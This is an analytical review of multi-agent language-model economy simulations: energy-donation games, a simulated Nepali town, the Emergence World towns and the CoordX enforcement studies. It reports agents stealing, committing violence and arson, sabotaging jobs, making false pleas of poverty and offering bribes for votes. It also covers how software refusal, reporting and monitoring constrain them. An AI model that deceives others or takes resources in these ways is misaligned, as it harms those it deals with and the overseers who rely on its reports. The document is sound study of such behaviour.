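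No agent in the competitive setting donated, though two of the five shut down in every run. In the cooperative setting, the small models kept reviving the large ones, which received 59 donations in the five runs. Qwen3.5-9B got back only 0.36 units of energy for each unit it spent, so reviving it lowered the total that the prompt told the agents to maximize. Each donation also used up a turn in which the donor could have worked. The agents could see one another's sizes, energy levels and recent results, so they had at least some of the information they needed to notice this. These excessive donations look like a failure of arithmetic, as does the weaker models' overfishing of GovSim's lake.

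When the designers removed the penalty for size, no agent shut down and no agent donated in either setting. Agents gave to rescue one another in both this economy and Zhang and Shang's, but here the competitive prompt was enough to stop the giving. Zhang and Shang's prompts prescribed no social or economic strategy, and agents in most of their worlds with jobs rescued or lent to one another.

In a separate experiment, an agent could spend 10 units to sabotage a job so that no one could earn anything from it. Only Qwen3-8B did so, four times in all, and only in the competitive setting. The other models' restraint does not show that they had scruples, because sabotage gave the saboteur no energy and used up its turn. In the one-turn rule, V is zero and w is the expected pay from a job, so an agent that cared only about its own energy would not sabotage jobs, even if it had no reluctance to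 do so. The prompt also did not tell agents to finish ahead of the others.

Selfishness was easier to find in the discussion before each round, when every agent recommended an action to every other. In the competitive setting, agents more often steered several others towards the same job while choosing a different one for themselves. Two agents who succeed at the same 500-unit job get 250 each, while the adviser doesn't have to share the reward for its own. The advice may also have been careless, and agents had little to gain from steering others when there were 12 jobs for five agents, and still six in a variant meant to test scarcity.

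Discussion also helped agents avoid choosing the same job. When they could talk, they did so 12.8 times per run in the competitive setting and 8.6 times in the cooperative one, compared with about 21 times in both settings without discussion.

In the competitive setting, some agents begged by recommending that others donate to them. This got them nothing in the main competitive runs. Everyone's energy was visible, which would also make it easy to detect false claims of poverty like those some agents made in Emergence World.

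These experiments used small models and five runs per setting. Masumori's OpenLife agents have to earn their running costs in the open world, but people created their accounts and repaired their failures. The project also had no control group.

### A town where agents keep their money

In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) built a much larger economy on the map of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal. One hundred agents work shifts, buy food, pay one another and talk. There are 762 businesses, and some agents own businesses whose prices and wages they can set. Money enters through tourists and government grants, and the program tracks every rupee. Regmi and colleagues analyzed 91 runs, most of them two simulated weeks long.

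In nine of the runs, the program gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents after one day. The recipients still held 96.7% of the money 311 simulated hours later. Their purchases averaged 2,096 rupees each, compared with 1,896 for the other agents. The difference of 200 rupees is 4% of the grant and small enough to be due to chance. Regmi and colleagues report that human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall.

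Money from tourists also stopped circulating, this time when it reached the businesses. When the researchers raised arrivals from one tourist every two hours to six an hour, business revenue grew from about 289,000 to 1,337,000 rupees per run, while wages grew only from 260,000 to 267,000. The share of revenue paid as wages fell from 90% to 20%.

Owners kept nearly all of the gain and workers got almost none, which resembles exploitation. But owners rarely changed their prices, and an owner trying to take as much as possible would have charged more when there were more tourists. Agents repriced about a dozen of the 3,981 menu items per run, no matter how many tourists came, and used the price tool about 18 times in some 28,000 tool calls.

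Regmi and colleagues then changed one part of the agents at a time. Replacing the model, Qwen3.8-27B, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b changed every outcome they measured. Median wealth fell by 22.9%, the Gini index rose by 5.8%, and 62.4% more agents moved between fifths of the wealth ranking. With nine matched pairs of runs, the reported p-value of 0.0039 means that each outcome changed in the same direction in all nine. Failed calls to economic tools also more than doubled, so some of these differences may be due to errors in using the tools rather than different economic choices.

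Removing memory had no detectable effect on the economy, but this is weak evidence because there were only six matched pairs, too few for the test to reach significance unless every pair moved the same way. Median wealth still fell by 4.1%. The agents had also made little use of their memory tools, at about 5% of their calls. Memory could have a much larger effect in a world where past robberies or debts matter.

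### Hoarding or inertia

An agent's bank balance does not show whether the agent is hoarding or inert. Hoarding means holding far more resources than it needs while others lack them, and inertia means leaving things as they are because nothing prompts a change.

The Pokhara agents had little need for money. Agents without a grant spent 1,896 rupees in 13 days, or about 146 a day. Median wealth was around 24,300 rupees, which would last more than five months at that rate. Regmi and colleagues describe no rent and no penalty for going hungry. A person in that position might not rush to spend a windfall either. The agents didn't meet the other half of the definition either, since none was going without something the money would have bought.

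The agents' other habits also point to inertia. They were as passive about prices as about spending, even though adjusting prices would have made owners richer. They also kept sending invitations to talk, though under Qwen these failed 97% of the time, mostly because the program limits how many conversations an agent can be in. In one run, agents received that explanation 3,894 times but didn't measurably shift to other actions.

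Language models show similar restraint elsewhere. In *SidConArena* (2026), a trading game, an agent with a scarce token accepted the first offer. A greedy agent would have waited, because others wanted the token and might have offered more. In *S²-MAS* (2026), a simulation of household budgets, a 9-billion-parameter model chose to spend 25.8% on average, compared with 38.4% for a rational benchmark. Its forecast of annual spending was 19.7% below the observed average. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) found that models advise people to spend less than they earn throughout their working lives, and to draw down their savings more slowly than economic theory recommends. An adviser gains nothing from a client's savings, so this thrift can't be greed. It may come from cautious personal-finance writing in the training data.

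Regmi and colleagues suggest, but haven't run, an experiment that would help settle the question. The prompt would remind owners that they can raise wages when a shift sells out. If the reminder alone made wages rise, the owners had been inert. If they still kept the money, hoarding would be more plausible, especially if their workers were short of food.

Zhang and Shang's worlds are no better as evidence of hoarding. An agent uses nearly 5 units a day, so it needs about 120 to last all 25 days. A typical world had about 307 units, including what the agents earned, enough for two or three of its six agents. An agent that kept everything while others died was usually just trying to cover its own future needs.

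The clearest case is the competitive setting of *The Energy Society*. Qwen3.5-4B earned roughly 1,800 units more than it spent over a run, enough for another 12 or 13 rounds, while two agents were shut down for lack of energy. That meets the definition, but Qwen3.5-4B had been prompted to maximize its own energy.

Inertia can also distort estimates of reluctance, κ. The one-turn rule treats an agent that passes up a profitable robbery as reluctant to take, but an owner that almost never changes a price might just as easily overlook a robbery tool, and its κ would then measure inattention. Offering the same agents a harmless opportunity worth as much as the robbery would help check for this. If they miss that too, their failure to rob is little evidence of reluctance.

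### How run length changes conclusions about wealth

In the simulated town of Pokhara, the agents' wealth ranking seemed almost fixed after two simulated weeks. The rank correlation between their starting and final wealth was 0.964, where 1 means that no agent changed place. Regmi and colleagues also ran the simulation for longer.

| Length of run | Runs | Rank correlation with starting wealth | Agents that changed fifth | Gini index | Share held by richest tenth |
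|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9 | 0.964 | 21% | 0.672 | 57.7% |
| 12 weeks | 4 | 0.832 | 45% | 0.654 | 54.1% |
| 26 weeks | 1 | 0.752 | 46% | 0.643 | 51.2% |

If wealth were reshuffled at random, 80% of agents would move to a different fifth of the wealth ranking, so the order was still far from random at 26 weeks. The last row, for 26 weeks, comes from a single run. But all four 12-week runs had a lower correlation than any of the nine two-week runs, so we can be fairly confident that the correlation falls in longer runs.

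The two-week correlation of 0.964 already hinted at slow movement, so interpreting it as "frozen" would have been a mistake. If the correlation had kept shrinking by the same proportion every two weeks, it would have fallen to 0.80 after 12 weeks and 0.62 after 26. The actual decline was slower.

Run length can also change a statistic when the economy itself is stable. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Nonergodicity, and Wealth Inequality: A Comment* (2026) reruns a conventional model, without language models, from the paper it comments on. The Gini index of dynasties' wealth, averaged over time for each dynasty, fell from 0.758 in a 50-year run to 0.570 in a 1,000-year run, because a dynasty's good and bad centuries cancel out over a longer period. The Gini index of wealth at the end of the run showed no such trend.

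The Gini indexes for Pokhara measure wealth at the end of the run, so this problem doesn't affect them. They fell only modestly, and in the 26-week run most of the drop came by week 10. Agents' wealth rankings changed more than the gap between rich and poor did.

The comparison between the cash grant and human households also depends on how long spending is measured. A well-known study behind the human figures measured spending from the 2001 American tax rebates over three months, whereas the Pokhara agents had 13 days. At the same slow rate, the agents would spend about 23% to 28% of their grants in three months, which is within the human range, but the estimates are too imprecise to support this projection, since the true rate could be zero. A grant in one of the 12-week runs would have tested it directly.

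## The Emergence World towns and their recorded crimes

In spring 2026 the New York company Emergence AI ran towns where agents needed money to stay alive and could steal it from one another, unlike the agents in the simulated Pokhara, who barely needed their money and had no tool for stealing it. Akkil and colleagues started five copies of the same town, each with ten agents, and ran them for 15 days in real time. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four.

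The crime totals ranged from zero in the Claude town to 683 in the Gemini town, and they made news in several countries. But they are a poor measure of taking. Akkil and colleagues sort the crimes in the mixed town by type, and only about a tenth were thefts. The rest were violence and arson, which gave the offender nothing it could spend.

### How agents earn, spend and steal

Each agent starts with 3 credits and an energy level that falls constantly. It dies if its energy reaches zero, and it can recharge only at home, where it pays in credits. Agents earn new credits through pitches. At regular intervals, they present their recent work at a landmark called Victory Arch, with a link to evidence such as a blog post or a log of code they ran, and vote on who deserves a grant. They can also pay one another. Nobody grows food or makes anything else that others need to live, so producing in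 this town mostly means doing work that other agents will vote to reward.

A thief has to be in the same place as its victim and close enough to pick its pocket. The thief takes all the victim's credits, up to 10, and then automatically runs home, where it can turn credits into energy. The victim and anyone nearby know who did it.

In the one-turn rule, the chance of success p is then close to 1, and no loot is wasted. The exposed share θ is 1 for a victim with 10 credits or fewer and two thirds for a victim with 15. A thief can roughly estimate V because its prompt lists the other residents and the bracket each one's credits fall in. The program never punished anyone, so q·s was zero. Victims cannot resist, so there is no decisiveness m to measure.

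On the first day every victim holds 3 credits, so stealing pays if 3 > κ + w, where κ is the agent's reluctance to steal, measured in credits, and w is the earnings it gives up by spending a turn on theft. Agents can win grants only at intervals, so w is often close to zero. If an agent wants credits and doesn't fear a victim that knows its name, leaving its neighbours alone suggests a κ of about 3 credits. Some agents may not have wanted credits, since many in these towns left theirs unspent.

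### Crime and survival in the five towns

| Town | Recorded crimes | Agents alive at the end | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, after about four days | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within seven days | 0 |
| Mixed | 237 or 352 | 3 | 15 |

The crime totals for the single-model towns come from the company's announcement of the study. Akkil and colleagues report 352 crimes for the mixed town in that announcement, but 237 in their paper.

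The Gemini and Grok towns had similar crime rates. The ten Gemini agents committed about 4.6 crimes per agent per day over 15 days. The Grok town's rate was about the same if all ten agents lived the full four days, or slightly higher if some died early. Crimes made up 5.3% of all actions in the Gemini town and 4.6% in the Grok town.

In the table, a town's crime count does not predict whether its population died out. The Gemini town had the most crime and lost nobody, while the GPT-5-mini agents committed two crimes and all died because they failed to do what survival required. Akkil and colleagues label the GPT-5-mini town "dysfunction without governance", although they define that label as requiring an intact population.

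The Claude agents focused on making laws. They cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour, which Akkil and colleagues treat as a sign of rubber-stamping. On the first day they passed an "inaction tax" to redistribute credits from stagnant agents. If seven agents impose a tax on the other three, it can take credits without their consent, and the crime count would not include it. The idea for the inaction tax came largely from the experimenters. The resource strategist proposed it, and that agent's prompt includes instructions to push for taxes, penalties and redistribution, and describes the ideal economy as one in which doing nothing is expensive.

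### Two agents behind most of the mixed town's crime

| Agent and role | Model | Violence | Thefts | Arsons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora, resource strategist | Gemini | 77 | 9 | 28 | 114 |
| Mira, behavior analyst | Gemini | 66 | 11 | 25 | 102 |
| Blackbox, intelligence specialist | Grok | 8 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Horizon, explorer | GPT-5-mini | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Kade, risk researcher | Claude | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
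| Anchor, conflict mediator | Gemini | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Spark, innovation leader | GPT-5-mini | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anvil, capability architect | Grok | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Genome, scientist | Grok | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lovely, community anchor | Claude | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 158 | 24 | 55 | 237 |

Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 crimes (91%) and 20 of the 24 thefts. Both ran on Gemini, but so did Anchor, which committed only three crimes although its role calls for "physical confrontations". The town's total therefore mostly reflects the behavior of two agents in a single run.

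Theft also moved fewer credits than payments and gifts did. The 24 thefts, at 10 credits each, could have taken at most 240 credits. Agents voluntarily transferred 4.44 credits per agent per day, or roughly 500 credits over the run if most of the seven deaths came around the eleventh day, as the company's announcement suggests.

The three survivors ended up very unequal. Their Gini index was 0.59, and the maximum for three agents is 0.67, so the richest must have held about nine tenths of their combined credits. Whether this was hoarding depends on how badly the other two needed credits. Akkil and colleagues had a language model search every logged action for violations. It flagged no hoarding in any town, but they acknowledge that it couldn't reliably detect hoarding.

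Akkil and colleagues' counts for the mixed town don't agree. The paper's breakdown adds up to 237 crimes, the announcement gives 352, and the language model flagged 600 violations because it also counted lies, failed attempts and agents' later mentions of a crime. Part of the gap between 237 and 352 may come from what counts as violence. According to the paper, the breakdown covers punches, thefts and arsons, yet the one act of violence listed for Kade was a threat. The breakdown also lists 28 arsons for Flora, but elsewhere the paper gives 56, which is more than the breakdown gives for the whole town. Using 56 would raise the total to 265, still well short of 352. The logs are public, so others can recount the crimes. Until someone does, a difference of a hundred crimes between two towns shouldn't carry much weight.

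Crime in the mixed town rose steeply and then levelled off. In the paper, Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behavior had saturated or that the agents had begun to restrain one another. A simpler explanation, based on the announcement, is that seven of the ten agents had died. Mira was probably one of them. The announcement describes how Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal and called this, in its diary, "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". It doesn't name the town, but the Claude and Gemini towns lost nobody, the GPT-5-mini agents never voted, and the Grok town lasted only about four days. Losing Mira, one of the mixed town's two main offenders, would reduce crime even if the remaining agents behaved as before.

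### A theft after an arson

Kade was one of two Claude agents in the mixed town. Flora began burning buildings on day 4, and by day 10 it had burned Kade's home and the public library twice each. Kade then threatened Flora ("You burned my home twice. You burned the Library twice.") and stole from it twice. These were Kade's only crimes in 4,122 actions. In the Claude town, the agent with the same name, role and model committed no crimes in 1,826 actions.

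Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's behavior depends partly on the norms of those around it. In the announcement they go further, writing that Claude agents adopted intimidation and theft, and suggesting that an agent that is safe on its own may pick up bad habits from its neighbours to keep up with them or stay alive. The evidence for this is weak. Only one of the two Claude agents, Kade, committed any crime. If Kade had been equally likely to offend on every action in both towns, all three crimes would still have fallen in the mixed town about a third of the time. Because the crimes belong to a single quarrel, it may be fairer to count them as one event, which on the same assumption would have fallen in the mixed town 69% of the time.

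The comparison also changes the provocation, as well as the agents around Kade. Nobody in the Claude town burned down a home, so its clean record doesn't show how a Claude agent responds to arson. Kade may have been willing to retaliate all along, and with no working police, taking Flora's credits was one of the few ways to punish Flora. The episode suggests that reluctance, κ, depends on what the victim has done, and that an estimate of κ from a town without provocation will be higher than one from a feud.

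Grok's crime rate changed much more, and in the opposite direction. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed town, a difference too large to be due to chance. Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to the influence of a "low-violation majority", though they later call the same town's population a "high-violation majority". "Low-violation" is the better description, because two agents committed nine tenths of the crimes.

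But the drop may come partly from which roles Grok played. The Grok town's rate is an average over all ten roles, while the mixed town had Grok agents in only three. In the Grok town, the first quarrel began when Blackbox punched Anchor, which punched back within a minute. About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor and stole its credits. In the mixed town, Anchor and Flora ran on Gemini, so their crimes didn't count towards Grok's rate. The role may matter a great deal, since Anchor committed 90% of the crimes in one study that Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran in a Grok-only rebuild of the town.

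Akkil and colleagues compare two risk researchers to show that the model matters more than the role. Crimes made up 0.07% of the agent's actions when it ran on Claude in the mixed town and 3.6% when it ran on Grok in the Grok town. This is good evidence that the same role doesn't produce the same behavior everywhere, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the role. The two agents also had different neighbours, so the model may not account for the whole difference.

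A better test would compare Blackbox, Anvil and Genome in the Grok town with the same three agents in the mixed town, since all three ran on Grok in both. If their crime rates were much lower in the mixed town, the most likely cause would be the other agents there. The three might still not have adopted their neighbours' norms, because with fewer aggressive neighbours they would have had fewer punches to return.

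### False pleas of poverty in the town without crime

The Claude agents committed no recorded crimes, but they had more confirmed cases of deception than agents in any other town. In a typical case, an agent told one neighbour after another that it had no credits and would shut down unless somebody sent it one, although the ledger showed that it still had some. This resembles taking, since a giver that knew the truth might not have consented.

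Akkil and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash read all 70,489 logged actions to find such cases. They then checked what it flagged as deception against the credit ledger and other records.

| Town | Flagged as deception | Confirmed deception | Of which false pleas of poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 18 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 7 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 3 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |

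The other 11 flags in the Claude town came from two experiments in which agents spread false claims to see whether others would catch them. In other towns, the classifier often flagged honest complaints about real thefts as lies. None of the confirmed cases in the mixed town involved a Claude agent.

The ranking makes the Claude town look worse than it should, partly because a plea sent to five neighbours counts five times. All 29 flags in the Claude town came from about six episodes. The Claude town also ran for far longer than the Grok town. Per day, the Claude agents made about 1.2 confirmed false pleas and the Grok agents made about 1.0.

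Some pleas may also reflect confusion rather than a scheme. In the Grok town, Mira announced that its energy was at 0% and begged for one credit while holding about 15, enough to recharge. It never recharged, although its prompt showed its balance. An agent lying for profit would presumably have spent some of the money, so Mira's behavior looks more like the failure that killed agents in these towns.

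A false plea also broke none of the rules that Akkil and colleagues print. The constitution, system prompt and tool descriptions in their appendix forbid only theft, violence and arson. They write that the rules prohibited deception and hoarding as well, but elsewhere in the paper they class deception among acts that break no explicit rule. The Claude agents' record is therefore consistent with following written prohibitions closely and being less careful where no rule was written.

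Agents also tried to trade favours for votes, mostly without success. The Grok agents offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times. Across all five towns, Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two deals for votes, one of which ended in a refund, and no completed bribes.

### What killed the agents and what crime paid

Much of the press coverage connects the crimes with the deaths. Angelo (2026) wrote in Fortune's *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* that Grok "committed 180 crimes and went extinct within 4 days". The figures are about right, but the wording suggests that the crimes caused the extinction. Live Science's title, *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, gives survival as the motive. Shaastra's magazine feature *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) opens by calling the result in all five worlds "chaos", which is wrong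 for the Claude town.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues examined the logs and found that the agents appeared to have died from lack of energy, not from crime. Agents died while they still held credits, because they had stopped recharging. Robbery therefore didn't kill these agents, and stealing more credits wouldn't have saved them unless they spent them. Theft could still have killed an agent by taking its last credits, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues don't describe any such case.

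They also conclude that crime gave the criminal nothing of value. This seems right for punches, threats and arson. The prompt presents violence as a way to restore an agent's "influence", one of four needs that it tracks, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues found that influence had no effect. The claim is too strong for theft, because thieves did get credits, which could buy energy. More accurately, theft was profitable, but many agents failed to use what they had.

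The text that the agents read suggests some reasons why they committed hundreds of crimes, even if most brought no material gain. It lists punching and intimidating alongside hugging and kissing as ways to gain influence, but adds that violence is criminal. The description of arson limits it to a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which reads like a plot suggestion. The conflict mediator's job is to "manufacture productive conflict", and the intelligence specialist's instructions include "Take what you can". Akkil and colleagues state that they included the crime tools to create moral dilemmas.

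The wording for theft is more discouraging. Agents read in the prompt that theft is illegal, risky and not recommended, and that it may damage relationships. This may be one reason thefts were much rarer than violence in the mixed town. But all five towns used the same text, so it can't explain why Gemini agents committed 683 crimes and Claude agents none. That difference must come from the models or from chance events whose effects grew over the run.

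It is hard to tell how much of the difference between towns is due to chance, because Akkil and colleagues publish one representative run per town. They write that they ran each configuration several times, and that the numbers varied but the overall pattern held. Hyland-Wood and colleagues write that there was only one run per model. The two accounts may differ because outsiders have only the published runs. Crime totals can vary widely even under identical rules, as in the rebuilt town, where three runs produced between 0 and 33 crimes. The exact totals therefore mean little, but the gap between 683 and zero probably reflects a real difference between the models, given the repeat runs that Akkil and colleagues describe.

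The results also don't rank the four companies' best models. Akkil and colleagues chose mostly cheaper versions, as the names "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" suggest, because running ten agents for 15 days takes many model calls. They also ran Grok without extended reasoning. They say they are neither ranking the models nor making causal claims about them. Heise online's *Research simulation* suggests that "mafia-like structures" may be behind Gemini's 683 crimes, and its playful tone makes these caveats hard to convey.

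### The case for long runs and mixed towns

Akkil and colleagues built the towns because they consider most tests of agents too short and too isolated. Such tests give one agent a clear task and score it within hours, whereas companies want to deploy agents that run for weeks and deal with other companies' agents. A model that passes a short test may behave differently once its memories accumulate or other agents provoke it. They therefore propose that safety tests place a model among a realistic mix of other agents. For agents in real use, they recommend software that makes forbidden actions impossible, instead of a prompt that only discourages them.

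The Emergence World data give some support for long runs. In the Claude town, the classifier flagged nothing on the first nine dates in the log, so a week-long test would have found no crime or deception there. In the mixed town, the Claude agent Kade committed its thefts on day 10. On day 12, Lovely, the other Claude agent there, published a statistical analysis of aggression among its neighbours, with four predictions to check later, and laid bricks for a monument to the agents that had died. Crime counts also leave out this kind of production.

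The towns already differed clearly in crime after a week, and Akkil and colleagues see this as a reason to hope that early data can predict later trouble.

The claim about mixed towns is also plausible, but a single mixed town can't establish it. A stronger design would keep every role fixed and change the model behind one agent at a time, with several runs of each version. Researchers could then see whether the same agent steals more among thieves, and whether it does so only after being robbed.

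A second season began on 29 June 2026. In JDN's interview *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026), the chief executive said that the characters and roles stay the same, while Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral models join the original four. The company is also adding unexpected shocks, which it calls "black swan events". These will make crime totals harder to compare across the two seasons, since a change could come from the shocks or from newer models. No results from the second season appear to be public yet, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues still relied on the first season's logs in November.

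## How agents respond to punishment and to blocked theft

The Emergence World towns had no working punishment, so their logs can't show whether agents take less when the expected penalty, q·s, rises. Hyland-Wood and colleagues varied the expected penalty in CoordX World, their rebuilt version of the town. Crime did not clearly fall when they introduced punishment, and the worst offender typically committed another crime on the turn after a sanction. This doesn't show that agents ignore punishment, because the expected penalty was smaller than the gain from a crime, so an agent that weighed the two would still have offended.

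It is also better evidence about violence than about theft, because most of the crimes were acts of intimidation. Intimidation earns the offender Influence, a score that the program tracks, but no credits.

### How the researchers set the gain from crime

CoordX World has ten agents with the same personas as in Emergence World. Each takes one turn per simulated hour, and a run lasts two or three simulated days. All the agents ran on Grok 4.20, because Hyland-Wood and colleagues wanted the hardest case and xAI had retired the version used in the original Grok town. Agents can work shifts for credits, and from the second study onwards, their Influence determines their pay.

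Because most crimes in the original towns brought the offender nothing useful, Hyland-Wood and colleagues rewarded crime in their second study. A punch or an act of intimidation earned 20g Influence, and a theft up to 10g credits, where g set the size of the reward. Before the pilot runs, they decided to set g to the lowest value of 1, 2 or 4 that produced at least ten crimes a day in a town without enforcement. Only 4 did, so an act of intimidation earned 80 Influence and a theft up to 40 credits. They also reduced the Influence earned from a hug, a kiss or a flirtation to less than the gain from a crime.

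In the main runs without enforcement, the town averaged 12.7 crimes a day. The researchers chose the settings to produce at least ten, so this average doesn't estimate how often Grok agents naturally offend. In *Propensity Inference*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers who adjust a test until bad behavior appears are partly selecting for chance results, so almost any later change to the test will seem to reduce the behavior. The comparisons in CoordX World mostly avoid this problem, because Hyland-Wood and colleagues made new runs for every condition, including the one without enforcement, and used the same g in all of them.

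The researchers also have an interest in the outcome. Hyland-Wood and Ewin designed the CoordX protocol, and all three authors designed the rule system that runs on it. CoordX is a shared, signed record of agents' actions that lets each party's software check actions against agreed rules and refuse those that break them. To limit the effect of this interest, the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run.

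### Crimes with and without enforcement

Study 2 compared four ways of treating crime, with five runs of three days each. In the first, nothing happened to offenders. In the second, a victim or witness could report a crime at the police station. The program accepted reports as proven at the rates at which police in New South Wales take legal action over similar crimes: 48.6% for intimidation, 30% for a punch, 21.1% for theft and 6.5% for arson. A proven report brought an immediate sanction. In the third, the signed record proved every accurate report. In the fourth, the program blocked all four kinds of crime before they took effect.

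| Treatment of crime | Crimes | By Anchor | By the other nine agents | Reports | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 152 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Proof at human rates | 267 | 249 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Certain proof | 260 | 251 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two conditions with punishment had 267 and 260 crimes, compared with 191 in the one without it. These totals are too close to rank because runs under identical rules varied so much. When proof was certain, one run had 2 crimes and another had 123.

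Anchor, the conflict mediator with a persona instruction to stir up confrontations, committed 827 of the study's 917 crimes, including those in six extra runs. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated a report against it as more conflict, not as a penalty. In the one-turn rule, an instruction like this amounts to a negative reluctance, κ, which gave Anchor a reason to attack even when it gained nothing. The extra runs, in which Hyland-Wood and colleagues switched off the effects of Influence, support this reading. This change removed most of the reward for violence, yet crime fell in only three of six matched pairs and rose in the other three.

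Among the other nine agents, crimes fell from 39 to 18 with proof at human rates, and to 9 with certain proof. If the drop from 18 to 9 is real, the prompt is a likelier cause than actual punishment, which was rarer with certain proof (11 sanctions compared with 17) because hardly anyone walked to the police station. With certain proof, agents read that "a reported crime is always proven", whereas in the other condition they read only that it may be.

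### The expected penalty for a crime

In Study 3, Hyland-Wood and colleagues let agents report crimes from anywhere and tested both kinds of proof again, with five runs of two days each. Agents reported about a third of crimes in both conditions, which was roughly double the earlier share with proof at human rates and eight times the earlier share with certain proof.

The chance of punishment, q, is the share of crimes reported multiplied by the share of reports proven. For intimidation, a sanction took 210 Influence from the offender, so the expected penalty per crime is 210q. In Study 3 with certain proof, agents reported 33% of crimes and 92% of the reports succeeded, which gives an expected penalty of 0.33 × 0.92 × 210, or about 64 Influence.

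| Runs | Crimes reported | Reports proven | Expected penalty | Crimes per day | Crimes per day without Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no enforcement | 2% | 0% | 0 | 12.7 | 2.6 |
| Study 2, proof at human rates | 16% | 40% | 13 | 17.8 | 1.2 |
| Study 2, certain proof | 4% | 100% | 9 | 17.3 | 0.6 |
| Study 3, proof at human rates | 32% | 42% | 29 | 15.4 | 2.8 |
| Study 3, certain proof | 33% | 92% | 64 | 11.8 | 1.1 |

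An act of intimidation earned 80 Influence, which was more than the expected penalty in every condition. Hyland-Wood and colleagues' own rough calculation for Study 3 gives similar expected penalties of 34 and 69. For intimidation to lose Influence on average, agents would have had to report more than 38% of crimes if every report were proven, or more than 78% if reports were proven at the human rate for intimidation. At Study 3's reporting rate, raising the sanction from 210 to about 260 would also have been enough if every report were proven.

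Crime didn't fall steadily as the expected penalty rose. The nine agents other than Anchor offended about as often in Study 3 with a penalty of 29 as in Study 2 with none. Within each study, they offended less when told in the prompt that proof was certain. This again suggests that they responded to the wording of the prompt, although with so few runs the pattern could be due to chance. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of certain proof from the effect of announcing it, and propose a test that would pair certain proof with the weaker announcement.

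Sanctions had no visible effect on the agents that received them. In Study 3, the median delay before a punished agent offended again was one simulated hour, which means it offended on its next turn. The same agent committed another crime after 49 of the 57 sanctions, and seven of the other eight sanctions came in the last two hours of a run, when little time remained to offend. But 54 of the 57 sanctions fell on Anchor, so this finding is largely about one persona. An agent that weighed gains against penalties would also have reoffended, because crime remained profitable despite the sanctions.

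Agents that reported crimes also took a risk, while everyone else benefited from any safety the reports brought. In Study 2, offenders committed 61 crimes against agents that had reported them, and in Study 3 they committed 32.

### Refusing the act

When the program refuses a crime, the chance of success, p, is zero, so the absence of completed crimes in those runs confirms only that the software worked. The agents' attempts are better evidence of their willingness to take, but the two studies differ. In Study 2, agents attempted only 37 crimes under refusal, 36 of them by Anchor, compared with 191 completed crimes without enforcement, which might suggest that agents give up when crime is impossible. In Study 1, however, they made 87 refused attempts in three runs, compared with 37 completed crimes in the three runs without enforcement.

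Partial refusal can also redirect crime. In some runs of Study 1, the program allowed a limited number of each type of crime, based on Australian victimisation rates. In one run, agents used up their allowance of intimidation and moved on to punching. A refusal rule therefore has to cover every harmful action. It may also interfere with honest work, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues didn't measure whether it does.

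The benefit of refusal doesn't depend on the researchers' product, CoordX. In a fourth study, the researchers divided the agents among three organisations. An ordinary central check run by one of these, Anchor, also kept crime at zero as long as Anchor was honest. When the researchers scripted Anchor to let its own agents offend and to erase the evidence, those agents committed 71 crimes. The CoordX record prevented crime even under those conditions.

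The victims of the dishonest host hardly adapted. None of the agents' 42 complaints succeeded, yet members of the two honest organisations went from filing 3 on the first day to 24 on the second. They didn't retaliate more often than under an honest host, and no agent proposed removing a member of the cheating organisation.

### Mediation, fines and sanctions in a marketplace

Refusal also did better than punishment in a marketplace where cheating is a form of theft. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) gave 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents three goods to trade. Each agent can produce only one good. It loses 1 point for each unit it makes and gains 3 points for each unit it consumes of the other two goods, so an agent that makes two units and swaps them for one of each of the others gains 6 − 2 = 4 points. An agent that receives an offer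 can accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Ng and Shen prompted the agents to maximise their own points and told them they had no obligation to cooperate.

Each version of the market ran once, for 200 rounds. The researchers added 4 programmed cheats after round 50, 4 more after round 100 and 8 more after round 150. The cheats always took the goods without delivering. The table gives the average points per honest agent for five of the eight versions.

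| Version | Rounds 1–50, no cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Automatic fines and suspensions | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Talk only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Court | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Sanctions by other agents | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The mediator is a program that is free to use. If both sides hand it a trade, it exchanges the goods simultaneously, so neither can cheat. In the sanctions version, an agent can spend 1 point to make another lose 3. In the court version, a complaint costs 1 point, a guilty agent pays 5, and the victim receives 3.

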